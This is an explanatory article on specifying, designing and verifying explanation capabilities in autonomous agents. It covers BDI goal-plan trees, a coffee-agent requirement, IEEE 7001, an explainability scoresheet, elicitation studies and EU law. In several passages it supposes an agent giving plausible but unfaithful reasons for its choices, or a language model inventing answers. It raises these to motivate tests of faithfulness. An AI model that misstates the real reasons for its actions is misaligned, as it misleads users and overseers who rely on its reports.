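# Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems: Specifying, Designing and Verifying Explanation Capabilities

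## What it means to engineer an explanation capability

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without a person directing each one. An explanation capability is the part of such a system that answers questions about the system's own behaviour, most often "why" questions. The system as a whole is explainable if the people or software agents who need an explanation of its behaviour can get one. Engineers build an explanation capability much as they would a safety function. They write down which questions it must answer, design the records and software that the answers depend on, and check the result.

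Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, give an example from the nuclear industry. A rover patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste and takes radiation readings at set waypoints. On the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, its sensors register an obstacle, so it drives to Waypoint C. The operator asks why it went to C instead of B. An answer needs the sensor reading, the software's interpretation of that reading, the rule against collisions and the change of plan, and some component has to find all four and put them into words. If the software discarded the reading once the rover turned away, nobody can recover it later.

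A safety inspector might instead ask why the rover can't go to Waypoint X, which is too close to a waste drum. The rover never tried to go there, so there may be no record to consult. Both questions are fairly ordinary, but this one needs a different mechanism, in which the explaining component makes the decision software evaluate the instruction without carrying it out.

### Explaining an agent and explaining a model

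Most research on explainable AI (XAI) starts with a trained machine-learning model and looks for what in the input produced a given output. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo et al., 2021) calls this data-driven XAI and distinguishes it from goal-driven XAI, which concerns robots and agents that can explain their behaviour to a lay user. An agent here is a program that pursues goals in an environment over time. The goal-driven literature is much smaller, as Winikoff (2026) notes in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*.

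The rover example shows why the techniques don't simply carry over. Suppose a neural network classifies the rover's camera images and a separate program picks the next waypoint. An XAI technique can show an engineer which pixels led the network to report an obstacle, but not why the rover then went to Waypoint C instead of waiting or going round the obstacle. That reason lies in the other program, and perhaps in a decision it made twenty minutes earlier. Explaining the classifier may still be useful, since a false obstacle would be the real cause of the detour, but it is only part of the answer.

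Engineers can often apply an XAI technique from outside to somebody else's finished model. An agent's explanation capability, however, depends on what the agent stored while it was running, so somebody has to decide what it will store before it runs.

### From explainable agency to a quality attribute

Programs that explain their own conclusions predate the current interest in XAI. Some early expert systems, which encoded specialist knowledge for tasks such as medical diagnosis, replayed their chains of reasoning on request. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) argued that agents need a more demanding ability, which they called explainable agency. Their example is a military robot that plans a mission, carries it out and is then debriefed by its human supervisor. They considered it far harder to explain a long stretch of activity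 afterwards than to explain single choices as they arise, as a recommender system does.

They asked for four abilities:

- The agent explains the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each.
- It reports what it did, at whatever level of detail the listener wants, and relates those actions to its goals and plans.
- It explains where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. This includes what it would have done had the situation been different.
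- It puts all of this in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

To support these abilities, Langley and colleagues proposed that an agent needs a way to represent its choices and its criteria for making them, an "episodic memory" that stores those choices and the reasons for them, and a way to search that memory to answer questions. Earlier agents built for military simulations of tactical air combat (1994) and small-unit tactics (2004) recorded their decisions and gave reasons on request, but they reacted according to stored knowledge and did not generate their own plans. Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four abilities. Their paper is two pages long and reports no implementation, so it is best read as a specification of the problem. They conceded that an agent could have all four abilities and still explain itself badly, so they also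 wanted evaluation criteria.

Two years later, a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in January 2019 led to a call to spread this work across software engineering. The seminar covered cyber-physical systems, such as self-driving cars and smart electricity grids, in which software controls physical processes. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, observed that several communities were already doing relevant research but had only weak links between them. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, which grew out of the seminar, proposed a division of labour. Requirements engineers would work out how to specify explainability, software engineers would design systems that are explainable from the start, and verification researchers would look for ways to check that a system is explainable and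 that its explanations are accurate enough.

Bohlender and Köhl called explainability a non-functional requirement, meaning a demand on how well a system does its work. "Quality attribute" means much the same thing. In *Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design*, Rodriguez and Thangarajah (2024) place explainability beside modularity and usability. They argue that every decision process in an agent should expose enough information to explain its outcome, and offer a reusable design for this, the TriQPAN pattern. Luckcuck and colleagues prefer to compare explainability with safety and security, which engineers also try to design in from the beginning. "Non-functional" is a little odd as a label for something that answers questions, because answering questions is a function. It helps to distinguish the explanation capability, which is a function that somebody builds, from explainability, which is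 the quality the system has if that function does its job for the people concerned.

The best argument for building explanation in is the rover's discarded sensor reading, but it isn't empirical evidence. Luckcuck and colleagues describe theirs as a vision paper, and Rodriguez and Thangarajah published in a conference track for blue-sky ideas; neither work compares designed-in explanation with retrofitted explanation. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* is a partial counterexample, because it generates explanations after the fact from an agent's log. However, the method assumes that the log holds every change of belief, every choice of plan and the text of the plans themselves. So it seems that the part that answers questions can be added late, provided that the log was designed early.

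As a quality attribute, explainability competes with others. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022) cites Chazette and colleagues, who counted 57 quality aspects that explainability can improve or harm, depending on the design. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), explanations can make software more transparent and easier to learn, but they can also harm performance and security and raise development costs. Standards only partly address explainability so far. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059, the international quality model for AI systems, has a heading for transparency but none for explainability. A second edition was still under development in mid-2026, and ISO lists explainability among the matters the new edition takes into account.

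### The vocabulary of explanation

Philosophers of science call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. Bohlender and Köhl illustrate the explanandum with a car's navigation system that plans the fastest way home. The driver wonders why the route leaves the freeway and rejoins it at the next junction. The explanandum is this detour, and the explanans is an accident on the stretch of freeway that the route avoids.

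The navigation system received a traffic message about the accident. An engineer could read the message log and understand the detour at once, but most drivers would do better with an accident symbol on the map, even though both contain the same crucial fact. Bohlender and Köhl therefore define an explanation relative to its audience. A representation *E* of some information explains *X* to a target group *G* if, and only if, processing *E* makes any representative member of *G* understand *X*. A system is explainable with respect to *X* and *G* if some means, such as a human expert or a printed manual, can produce such an *E*. If the system itself can produce it, they call the system self-explainable. Under this definition, a claim that a system is explainable has to specify what is explained and to whom.

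*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions and concludes that neither this wording nor any other applies universally. Its own first version requires only that an explanation *contribute* to understanding, which seems more realistic because people often need several exchanges before they understand something. Its stricter version requires provably correct information that measurably helps. The paper grants that explanations don't strictly need these properties, but adds them because explanations based on false information are undesirable. The looser version is probably more useful for engineering, because a tester has to be able to call an output an explanation before finding out whether it is true.

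A local explanation covers one decision, such as tonight's detour, while a global explanation covers how the system works in general, such as how it weighs traffic reports when it compares routes. A driver may want only local explanations. Somebody deciding whether to approve the navigation system for a fleet of ambulances would want global ones as well.

A contrastive question has the form "why *X* rather than *Y*?", where *X*, called the fact, happened and *Y*, called the foil, did not. People often leave the foil unspoken. For example, a driver who asks "why this route?" means "why not stay on the freeway?" The foil matters because it shows which part of the explanation the questioner is missing. Both routes lead home, so naming the destination would not answer the driver's question. Winikoff distinguishes contrastive questions, which concern the reasons for something the system did, from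 counterfactual questions, which concern a hypothetical, such as which route the system would have chosen had there been no accident.

Faithfulness is the match between the reasons an explanation gives and the reasons that produced the behaviour. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) contrasts a faithful explanation with a justification, which argues that a decision was right but need not reflect how the system reached it. Suppose the navigation system chose the detour to avoid a toll, and the detour also happened to be quicker. The message "this route is quicker" would be true and would satisfy most drivers, but it would not be faithful. Somebody would have to check the message against the decision process to find the problem, because the map would only confirm that the route is quicker.

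### BDI agents and goal-plan trees

That check is easiest when the decision process is written in terms that people can read, so much of the research on explaining agents uses belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Beliefs, desires and intentions are data structures that hold, respectively, statements about the world, goals, and the plans the agent has committed to. The programmer writes each plan with a trigger, a context condition and a body. In AgentSpeak, a well-known language for BDI agents, an event such as a new goal retrieves the plans with a matching trigger, as Davies and Esfandiari describe. The agent discards plans whose context condition does not fit its current beliefs, commits to one of the rest and executes its body, which consists of actions and further goals.

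Each of those steps is a point at which an observer can ask "why?" and find a symbolic answer. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, adds a reason from psychology, drawing on Bertram Malle's finding that people explain their own actions in terms of desires, beliefs and "valuings", which are judgements that an option is good or bad in some respect. An explanation in the same terms should be easier to follow. This advantage is limited to agents programmed with such steps. A neural network policy, for example, has no list of plans to consult.

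A goal-plan tree draws the whole structure as one diagram, linking each goal to the plans that can achieve it and each plan to its actions and sub-goals. Winikoff gives a compact definition, in which *GT* is a tree and the vertical bar means "or":

```
GT    ::= (ActionName, Pre, Post) | (GoalName, Type, Child+)
Child ::= (Cond, GT)
Type  ::= all | seq | one | sone | xone
```

The leaves are actions, each with a precondition that must hold before the agent can act and a postcondition that holds afterwards. Every other node is a goal with at least one child, and its type determines what the agent does with the children. The agent carries out every child of an *all* goal in any order, and every child of a *seq* goal in sequence. For a *one* goal, it picks a single child whose condition holds. For a *sone* goal, it also picks a single child but considers the children in a fixed order, so a child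 is eligible only if the conditions of all the earlier ones are false. The children of *xone* goals have mutually exclusive conditions, so at most one is available at any time.

Winikoff and colleagues use a small example that makes methods easy to compare. An agent has the goal of getting coffee and three plans for doing so. The agent's colleague Ann has a coffee machine in her office.

| Plan | Condition | Steps, in order | Result |
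|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a staff card; go to the kitchen; get coffee | Bad coffee, free |
| Office | Ann is in her office | Go to the office; take a coffee pod; get coffee | Good coffee, free |
| Shop | The agent has money | Go to the shop; pay; get coffee | The best coffee, at a price |

The top goal is of type *one* and each plan is of type *seq*. Getting a staff card is a sub-goal with two options. The agent can use its own card, if it has one, or a colleague's, if a colleague is available. Several of the conditions in the table can hold at once, so they limit the agent's choice but don't always determine it.

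### What the explanations are for

People often want explanations so that they can trust a system, but a more careful aim is calibrated trust, where people rely on the system as far as it deserves and no further. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a finding that explanations can compensate for mildly undesirable behaviour by an agent. A company selling the agent would welcome that effect, but if the behaviour points to a real fault, the explanation should lead users to trust the agent less. Rosenfeld and Richardson observe that explanations in recommendation and training systems will probably need to persuade people to choose a certain action. Designers who measure success by user acceptance have little reason to prefer a faithful explanation to an appealing justification.

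An engineer debugging a system may be satisfied with a plan's identifier and a raw list of events, and tidying that list too much could hide the fault. The same list is nearly useless to most other people. An operator in an emergency may need one short sentence. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much information could delay the operator's own decisions at a critical moment.

Explanations also matter for accountability. The Dagstuhl seminar counted lawyers, insurers and auditors among the people who need to understand what a system did. They may investigate long after the event, and if the record leaves out the options the system rejected, they can't tell whether it ignored a safer one. But a full record takes up storage and can expose information that the owner has good reason to protect. Bohlender and Köhl note that a security policy may forbid explanations that leak certain information.

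They separate information from its representation, which resolves some of these conflicts. A system can keep one detailed record and use it to produce a map symbol, a sentence or a full trace, depending on who is asking. This separation does not help when the conflict is over the information itself, such as when an insurer wants data that the security policy keeps secret.

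## Specifying what a system must be able to explain

A usable explainability requirement specifies what the system must explain, to whom, when and in what form, and it includes a measure that the customer and supplier can both use to check whether it has been met. If the contract for the waste-store rover required only that "the system shall be explainable", the supplier could deliver a printed manual or a raw event log and claim to have complied. An operator who wanted to know why the rover went to Waypoint C could not cite any clause that required the system to explain it.

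The customer can't copy an explainability requirement from elsewhere because, as Luckcuck and colleagues point out, nobody has an easily reusable, detailed definition of what makes an autonomous system explainable. They add that these systems may make surprising decisions, so it isn't always obvious which explanations will be useful.

### From a definition to a threshold

Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) observed in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* that people who demand explainability often don't make clear what they mean. They hoped that engineers would eventually have a standard process for certifying systems as explainable, and used a hypothetical hiring system to sketch how this might begin. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023) restated the 2019 paper's definition in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*. It resembles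 the one by Bohlender and Köhl but adds an operating context *C*, in which some means *M* must give the target group *G* an explanation *E* of the explanandum *X*.

To write a requirement, a customer replaces each letter with something specific. For the rover, the requirement might be that the operator (*G*) can get an explanation of any change of waypoint (*X*) from the rover itself (*M*) during a patrol (*C*). The context matters because an operator watching the rover approach a waste drum has seconds to read an explanation, while an investigator has days. Bohlender and Köhl suggested adding a context for this reason.

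Filling in the blanks still doesn't specify how good *E* has to be. Bohlender and Köhl insist that people must actually understand the explanandum, because they can feel that they understand something when they don't. Understanding can be tested by its effects, such as whether an engineer can fix a bug after reading the explanation, but an engineer who is given the finished fix can pass that test without understanding the bug.

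Bersani and colleagues turn the definition into a requirement by adding a number:

```
Q_E(M) ≥ ε
```

Here *Q_E(M)* is the quality of the explanation that the means *M* produces, and the stakeholder chooses the threshold *ε*. In the paper's example, a robot and a nurse in a hospital compete for the same medical kit. The nurse wants to know what decides the outcome, so that she can turn to other urgent work when she is unlikely to get there first. The context consists of measured factors, such as the robot's battery charge and both parties' speed and starting position.

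They offer two ways to compute the quality. In one, the nurse rates a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and the system passes if the average exceeds, say, 4. In the other, several explainers explain the same situation. If *σ* is the spread between their explanations, the system passes when 1 − *σ* is above a threshold such as 0.9.

Both are easy to calculate, but neither measures what the definition requires. A nurse could give 5 out of 5 to a clear explanation that is false. Several explainers could agree and all be wrong, especially if they learned from the same data. Bersani and colleagues acknowledge that *σ* needs a careful definition when an explanation is more complicated than a single number. So the formula is a useful template, but most of the difficulty lies in choosing *Q*.

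The same framework sorts systems into four levels and lists what engineers have to build for each.

| Level | What the system does | What engineers must provide |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Ignores any need for explanation | Nothing |
| L2 | Recognises that something needs explaining and collects data about the context | Factors that the target group can interpret, with measurements available when the behaviour occurs |
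| L3, local | Explains *X* in one specific context | A measurable sign of *X*, and an explanation that adds up the effects of the factors |
| L4, global | Explains how changes in the context affect *X* on average | The expected distribution of *X*, given the factors |

L2 is perhaps the most useful line in the table, because it requires data collection before the system can answer anything. To produce the sum of effects in L3, Bersani and colleagues suggest training a model to predict who will get the kit and then applying LIME, which approximates a complex model around one case with a simpler one. The result might be that the robot's speed did most to reduce the nurse's chances. L3 is more restrictive than it looks, because this would explain the outcome but not tell her why the robot decided to fetch that kit. The ranking is also questionable, since a system can have a good manual (global)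 and no way to explain a single decision (local). Bersani and colleagues worked through the hospital scenario on paper and did not try the metrics on real nurses.

Researchers also disagree about whether explainability is a functional or non-functional requirement. *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement* rejects the usual "non-functional" label and tries to combine the perspectives of lawyers, end users and machine-learning engineers. One need can produce both kinds of requirement. For *Persona-Based Requirements Engineering for Explainable Multi-Agent Educational Systems*, Zheng, Turner and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which medical students practise on an artificial patient. To meet a student's need to understand why the software ruled out a diagnosis, they wrote a functional requirement that the system display the main features that counted against it. They also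 wrote a non-functional requirement that the explanation appear within 500 milliseconds and be understandable to someone with a second-year student's knowledge.

A tester can measure the 500 milliseconds, but the requirement includes no test for "understandable". More than 78% of the students surveyed said that the simulator had improved their clinical reasoning, but they were judging the simulator as a whole.

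Zheng and colleagues also wrote a profile of each software agent that includes the limits of what it can explain. For example, an agent might be able to report which features mattered but not what would have happened otherwise. It is sensible to include these limits in a specification so that a customer doesn't assume every question will get an answer.

### Stakeholders and the IEEE 7001 scale

Official checklists are often no more precise than the rover's contract. The two questions about explanation in the European Union's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI are whether the developer explained the system's decisions to users and whether it keeps surveying users to see if they understand those decisions. A developer could answer yes to both after publishing a vague help page and a questionnaire.

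IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, goes further by separating the people who need information. It defines five groups:

- end users
- the wider public and bystanders
- safety certifiers
- investigators of incidents and accidents
- lawyers and expert witnesses

Each group has its own scale of transparency. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the scale for end users, which runs from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below shows how it applies to the rover.

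| Level | What the end user gets | What the rover's operator might get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | Only the rover's movements |
| 1 | General information on how the system works, including any data it uses | A manual that describes how the rover chooses waypoints |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | A manual that the operator can question |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" about specific cases | "Why did you go to Waypoint C?" |
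| 4 | Answers to hypothetical "what if?" questions | "What would you do if Waypoint C were blocked too?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A running commentary that gives a new operator more detail |

A customer can now ask for level 3 instead of "explainable", which is an improvement. But level 3 doesn't specify which "why" questions the system must answer or whether the answers must be true. A rover that invented a plausible reason for every detour would appear to qualify. Much of the standard also concerns transparency more broadly, such as warning bystanders that sensors are collecting information about them.

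Sorting requirements by group assumes that people keep to their own group's viewpoint. Winikoff and colleagues report that when Hoffman and colleagues interviewed a range of stakeholders, they found that people often adopted the viewpoints of other roles as well as their own at different times. A rover operator who has just seen a near miss may want what an accident investigator would want. It therefore seems safer to tie a requirement to a purpose, such as finding out why a detour happened, than to a job title.

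Hoffman's interviewees needed both local and global explanations, and the global ones had to include the system's biases, assumptions and limits. Edge cases particularly helped them see where the system stops working well. They also benefited from access to developers and trusted practitioners, which no software feature can replace.

### The scoresheet, field by field

Winikoff and colleagues designed their scoresheet to add detail that IEEE 7001 lacks. A buyer can use it to compare finished systems, and the authors suggest that a customer could also use it to specify one that hasn't been built.

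| Field | Possible entries | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Whether source code and training data are available; whether there is access to developers and trusted domain experts | Code and data help people to interpret and check explanations, especially with an expert to guide them |
| Veracity | Reliability: low, high or not applicable; the steps that ensure it | An explanation that misstates the real reasons may be worse than none |
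| Global explanations | *How* the system works; *how well* it works | People need to know its performance and limits as well as its mechanism |
| Features of local explanations | Customised to the individual; interactive; with an indication of confidence; with an indication of scope | People need different answers, and a complete answer may be too long to give at once |
| Concepts | Examples, features, beliefs, events or percepts, goals, actions, preferences, values, other | They show roughly what the explanations look like |
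| Questions about the past | Did? Why? Why not? Contrastive | "Why?" is the most common type, and people naturally ask contrastive questions |
| Questions about the future | Will? Why? Why not? Contrastive | A system that plans may be able to report what it intends or expects |
| Hypothetical questions | What if? How to be? How to still be? | They help people to explore other situations and outcomes |
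| Automation | Full, partial or manual | A person may have to put the answer together |

The "scope" entry refers to how far an explanation generalises. A bank's software might report that salary decided a loan application, but this may hold only while the applicant's debts stay within a certain range. "How to be?" asks what would have to change to produce a given outcome. For the coffee agent, this might be "what would make you go to the shop?" "How to still be?" asks what could change without affecting the outcome, which might be "what could change without stopping you from using the kitchen?"

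A separate checklist supports the two global entries, *how* and *how well*. Ticking *how* normally requires describing both the system's structure and its process, while ticking *how well* requires describing its performance, risks and limitations. If the system learned from data, the checklist also covers where the data came from and how the developers prepared it.

Reliability is the hardest entry to fill in. We can be more confident in explanations that the system generates directly from the module that made the decision, or from a log of what that module did. If they come from a separate model that imitates the decision module, someone has to test how closely the two match. Winikoff and colleagues suggest looking for two situations, A and B, in which the system behaves differently. If its explanation for what it did in A mentions only things that are equally true in B, something else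 must have caused the difference.

Compared with IEEE 7001, the additions are veracity, how well the system works, confidence, scope, concepts, automation and four question types ("why not?", contrastive, "how to be?" and "how to still be?"). An appendix to the standard that assesses a medical diagnosis system illustrates the gap. It specifies that clinicians get interactive information on how the system works and can ask "why?" and "what if?". It does not specify how anyone would know that an answer reflects the actual reason for a diagnosis, or whether a clinician can ask what would have led to a different one.

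The scoresheet is less demanding than IEEE 7001 about logging. The standard requires an event data recorder for incident investigators, whereas Winikoff and colleagues don't require a log because a system can produce explanations without one. That is true of explanations in general, but someone investigating an accident a month later would have good reason to prefer the standard's requirement.

Winikoff and colleagues filled in the sheet for six systems, including a mobile service robot that performs tasks such as serving hot coffee with sugar. Its planner accounts for how long each action takes as well as what the action achieves. The robot logs what it did and why, which provides the information needed to answer a broad range of questions. Reliability is high because this information comes directly from the planner, but the developers have to construct the answers by hand. The sheet's automation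 field shows this, while a buyer who looked only at the question types might expect the robot to answer questions itself.

### A requirement for the coffee agent

A contract must specify which questions the system has to answer and what happens if the answers are late or wrong. A scoresheet entry such as "contrastive" gives only the kind of question. The coffee agent is simple enough that its contract can be written out in full. It can get coffee from the kitchen if a staff card is available, from Ann's office if she is in, or from the shop if the agent has money. The numbers below are illustrative, and an actual employer would choose its own.

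| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| What | The agent explains its choice between kitchen, office and shop on any run. It answers "why this plan?", "why this plan rather than that one?" for each of the other two plans, and "why did you bring no coffee?" |
| To whom | The member of staff who ordered the coffee and has never seen the agent's program |
| When | On request, from the moment the agent chooses a plan until 30 days after the run, and within 2 seconds of the question |
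| Form | At most two English sentences about beliefs, goals and preferences, without plan identifiers or the name of anyone who lent a staff card |
| Content | If the rejected plan's condition was false, the answer names that condition. If the condition was true, the answer names the preference that decided against the plan. If the log does not settle the matter, the agent admits it |
| Measure | The agent passes all three tests described below |

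The first test is coverage. Four beliefs determine which plans are available: whether the agent has its own card, whether a colleague can lend one, whether Ann is in her office and whether the agent has money. If each can be true or false independently, there are 2⁴ = 16 situations. In 15 of them at least one plan is available, so the tester asks one plain "why" question and two contrastive ones in each. In the remaining situation the agent can't get coffee, and the tester asks why not. That makes 15 × 3 + 1 = 46 questions, and the agent has to answer every one in the right form and on time.

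For the second test, the tester compares each answer with the decision log, and any mismatch is a failure. The third test requires at least 16 out of 20 staff who have read a sample of answers to correctly predict what the agent would do if the stated reason no longer held.

Suppose the agent has a card and money, Ann is out, and the agent prefers free coffee. It goes to the kitchen. If asked why it chose the kitchen rather than the shop, it should answer that kitchen coffee is free and that it prefers not to pay. When it has no money, the correct answer is that it couldn't pay. An agent that always said it couldn't pay would sound reasonable to the staff, but it would fail the second test whenever it had money.

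The truth test compares the agent's answers with what it believed, which may have been false. For example, the agent may have believed Ann was out when she was in her office with the door closed. *In Terms of Explainability* similarly argues that engineers can build provably correct models of a system, but that a completely correct model of its context is an idealisation. The agent should therefore answer "I believed Ann was out", which can be true even if its sensor data about Ann was wrong.

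Writing the requirement down also exposes a conflict between explanation and privacy. "I believed Ann was out" reveals something about Ann's movements to a colleague. If the employer objects, the content rule has to allow a vaguer reason, such as "the office machine was unavailable", and the tester has to accept it as true. The requirement also doesn't cover how the agent obtained its staff card. Anyone concerned about borrowed cards would have to add that question and tests for it.

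### Where the scoresheet stops

A scoresheet for this agent would have ticks for "why?" and "contrastive", for beliefs, goals and preferences, and for full automation. It would not record the 46 questions, the 2 seconds or the 16 people out of 20, so an agent that answered only half of the questions could receive the same ticks. The sheet shows which features exist, and a buyer can use it to draw up a shortlist or check a draft contract for omissions.

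Even a tick depends on who needs the information. Winikoff and colleagues tell assessors to identify the stakeholders, their goals and the acceptable level of risk before they start. An elderly person with a domestic robot needs less information about its limitations than the agency that certifies it, so the same manual could earn a tick for one and not for the other. Two sheets can be compared only if the assessors had the same stakeholders in mind.

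The reliability field is useful for catching obvious problems. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a city visit and then explain its recommendations, and it did better than they expected across the question types. They still concluded that nobody should rely on its explanations, because they had no information about any steps taken to make the explanations reflect its actual reasons. Without a separate field for veracity, ChatGPT would have looked like one of the stronger systems.

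But "high" can mean different things. For the service robot, it meant that the answer came from a log of the actual events. The sheet for a multi-robot search-and-rescue system describes its explanations as reliable because they come directly from the policy that the robots learned, but they describe likely paths rather than any particular run. An investigator who wanted to know why two robots collided would get an accurate account of what such robots tend to do, but not of what happened in that collision.

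Neither judgement is tied to a number. The sheet does not set an error rate at which "high" becomes "low", or name a standard set of test situations. Its free-text box for the steps that ensure reliability is more informative than the rating, so a buyer should read that first. Only Winikoff and colleagues had used the scoresheet when they published it. It isn't known whether independent assessors would give the same system the same rating, or how well the sheet works for specifying a new system.

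### Finding out what people want explained

The coffee requirement lists three kinds of question because they seemed sensible. Real projects need to find out what people will ask, and asking them directly can mislead. Klünder, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, describe two known biases. Hypothetical bias arises because people have to imagine a need they don't currently have. The "why-not mentality" leads people to say yes to any explanation on offer because they see no harm in having it, but unnecessary explanations can make software harder to use and increase the user's mental load.

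Klünder and colleagues compared focus groups, interviews and an online survey at a large German IT consulting company, using its personnel management software as the case. They also tested the effect of a taxonomy of explanation needs. The taxonomy came from *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, which drew on a survey of 84 people, and its categories include system behaviour, interaction and domain knowledge. Some participants saw it from the start. Others first listed their needs freely and saw it afterwards, with these results:

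| Method | Participants | Distinct needs | Per participant | Per hour of people's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Interviews | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Survey | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

Interviews produced the most explanation needs for the time spent, and the survey produced the most overall. Only about 25 needs came up in both, so a team that uses only one method will probably miss many. Of the 895 people who started the survey, only 277 finished it and 188 gave usable answers.

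Showing the taxonomy late seemed to help. Interviewees who first spoke freely named an average of 14.8 distinct needs, compared with 11.7 for those who saw the categories immediately. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only nine people and one engineer did most of the sorting. Waiting to show the taxonomy takes little effort in any case.

Personnel software is also very different from a robot. System behaviour accounted for only about 15% to 26% of the explanation needs, depending on the method. Domain knowledge usually accounted for more, and some "needs" were requests for missing features. An engineer working on an autonomous system would want evidence about the questions people ask machines that act.

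*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles et al., 2025) surveyed 100 people online about what they would want to ask a household robot. Participants watched short videos of robots cooking, cleaning or folding clothes, and read reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They wrote down their questions and rated how important it was that the robot could answer them. The researchers sorted the 1,893 usable questions into 12 categories.

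| Category | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| Assessment of its own performance | 10.7% | "How easy did you find closing the cupboard?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
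| How it decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |

"Why" questions made up less than a tenth of all questions and had the second-lowest average importance. Questions about potential issues were even less frequent, but participants rated them the most important. Only 28% of the "why" questions stated a contrast, which supports the idea that a system has to infer the foil. Self-described novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while experienced users asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions.

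These results suggest that the coffee requirement is too narrow. Staff might care more about what the agent does if it spills the coffee than about why it chose the kitchen. The results also affect what engineers need to store, since a robot can't report a cooking temperature that it never logged. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to the relevant records may make up an answer.

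Still, this evidence is too weak to justify dropping "why" questions. The participants watched other people's robots for about 35 seconds at a time, and few of the written reports described failures. Someone whose own robot has just broken a plate may rank the questions differently. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because a second person who sorted a sample of 96 questions agreed with the original category 79% of the time.

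A list of users' questions also shows how many of them a system can handle. Goel, Sikka and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model*, collected 52 questions from five focus groups with 15 prospective users of Skillsync, which matches companies' training needs with college courses. At the time, their question-answering agent handled only questions about vocabulary and tasks, which made up 18 of the 52. Ten others were about how Skillsync does its work, which is closer to what most people mean by an explanation.

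Attempts to automate this stage have had mixed results. *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025) describes a method that derives requirements from user reviews. In its comparative study, people generally preferred human-written requirements, particularly for relevance and correctness. The method also needs reviews from people who have used the system, so it is better suited to later versions of a product than to a new robot.

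Less is known about what happens to these requirements once a company has them. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), an ongoing study with Daimler Truck, follows practitioners as they elicit, specify and validate explainability requirements for AI-based systems. Its team knew of no earlier study of all three steps in a real-world setting. For now, engineers have decent evidence on how to collect explanation needs but very little on whether the resulting requirements lead to better explanations.

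### What European law requires

Some explanations are compulsory even if users don't ask for them in an interview. The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring and safety components of certain regulated products. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where relevant, the instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities for providing information that helps explain its output, and the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret its logs.

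Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant might qualify, but the rover's operator would not, because a detour to Waypoint C is not a decision about a person.

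The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for regulated products. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so people probably cannot make much use of it before December 2027.

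The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means (Article 15). In the *SCHUFA* case (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The company that produces the score can therefore owe this information even if the lender issues the rejection.

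The court went into more detail in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every computational step would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests involved.

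"Actually applied" is close to a legal demand for faithfulness, and it would rule out an appealing justification that played no part in the decision. Most of the other wording is hard to test. An engineer can check whether the instructions contain a section on logs, or whether an answer to a GDPR request arrived within the usual one-month limit, but "sufficiently transparent", "clear and meaningful" and "main elements" have no specified test population, error rate or threshold like Bersani and colleagues' *ε*.

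The court in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment came closest to a testable specification when it suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. If a company states that an extra €300 of monthly income would have secured the contract, a tester can change only that figure, rerun the credit check and see whether the result changes. But the court offered this as one way to comply, so companies can still choose a vaguer one.

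## Recording decisions so that they can be explained later

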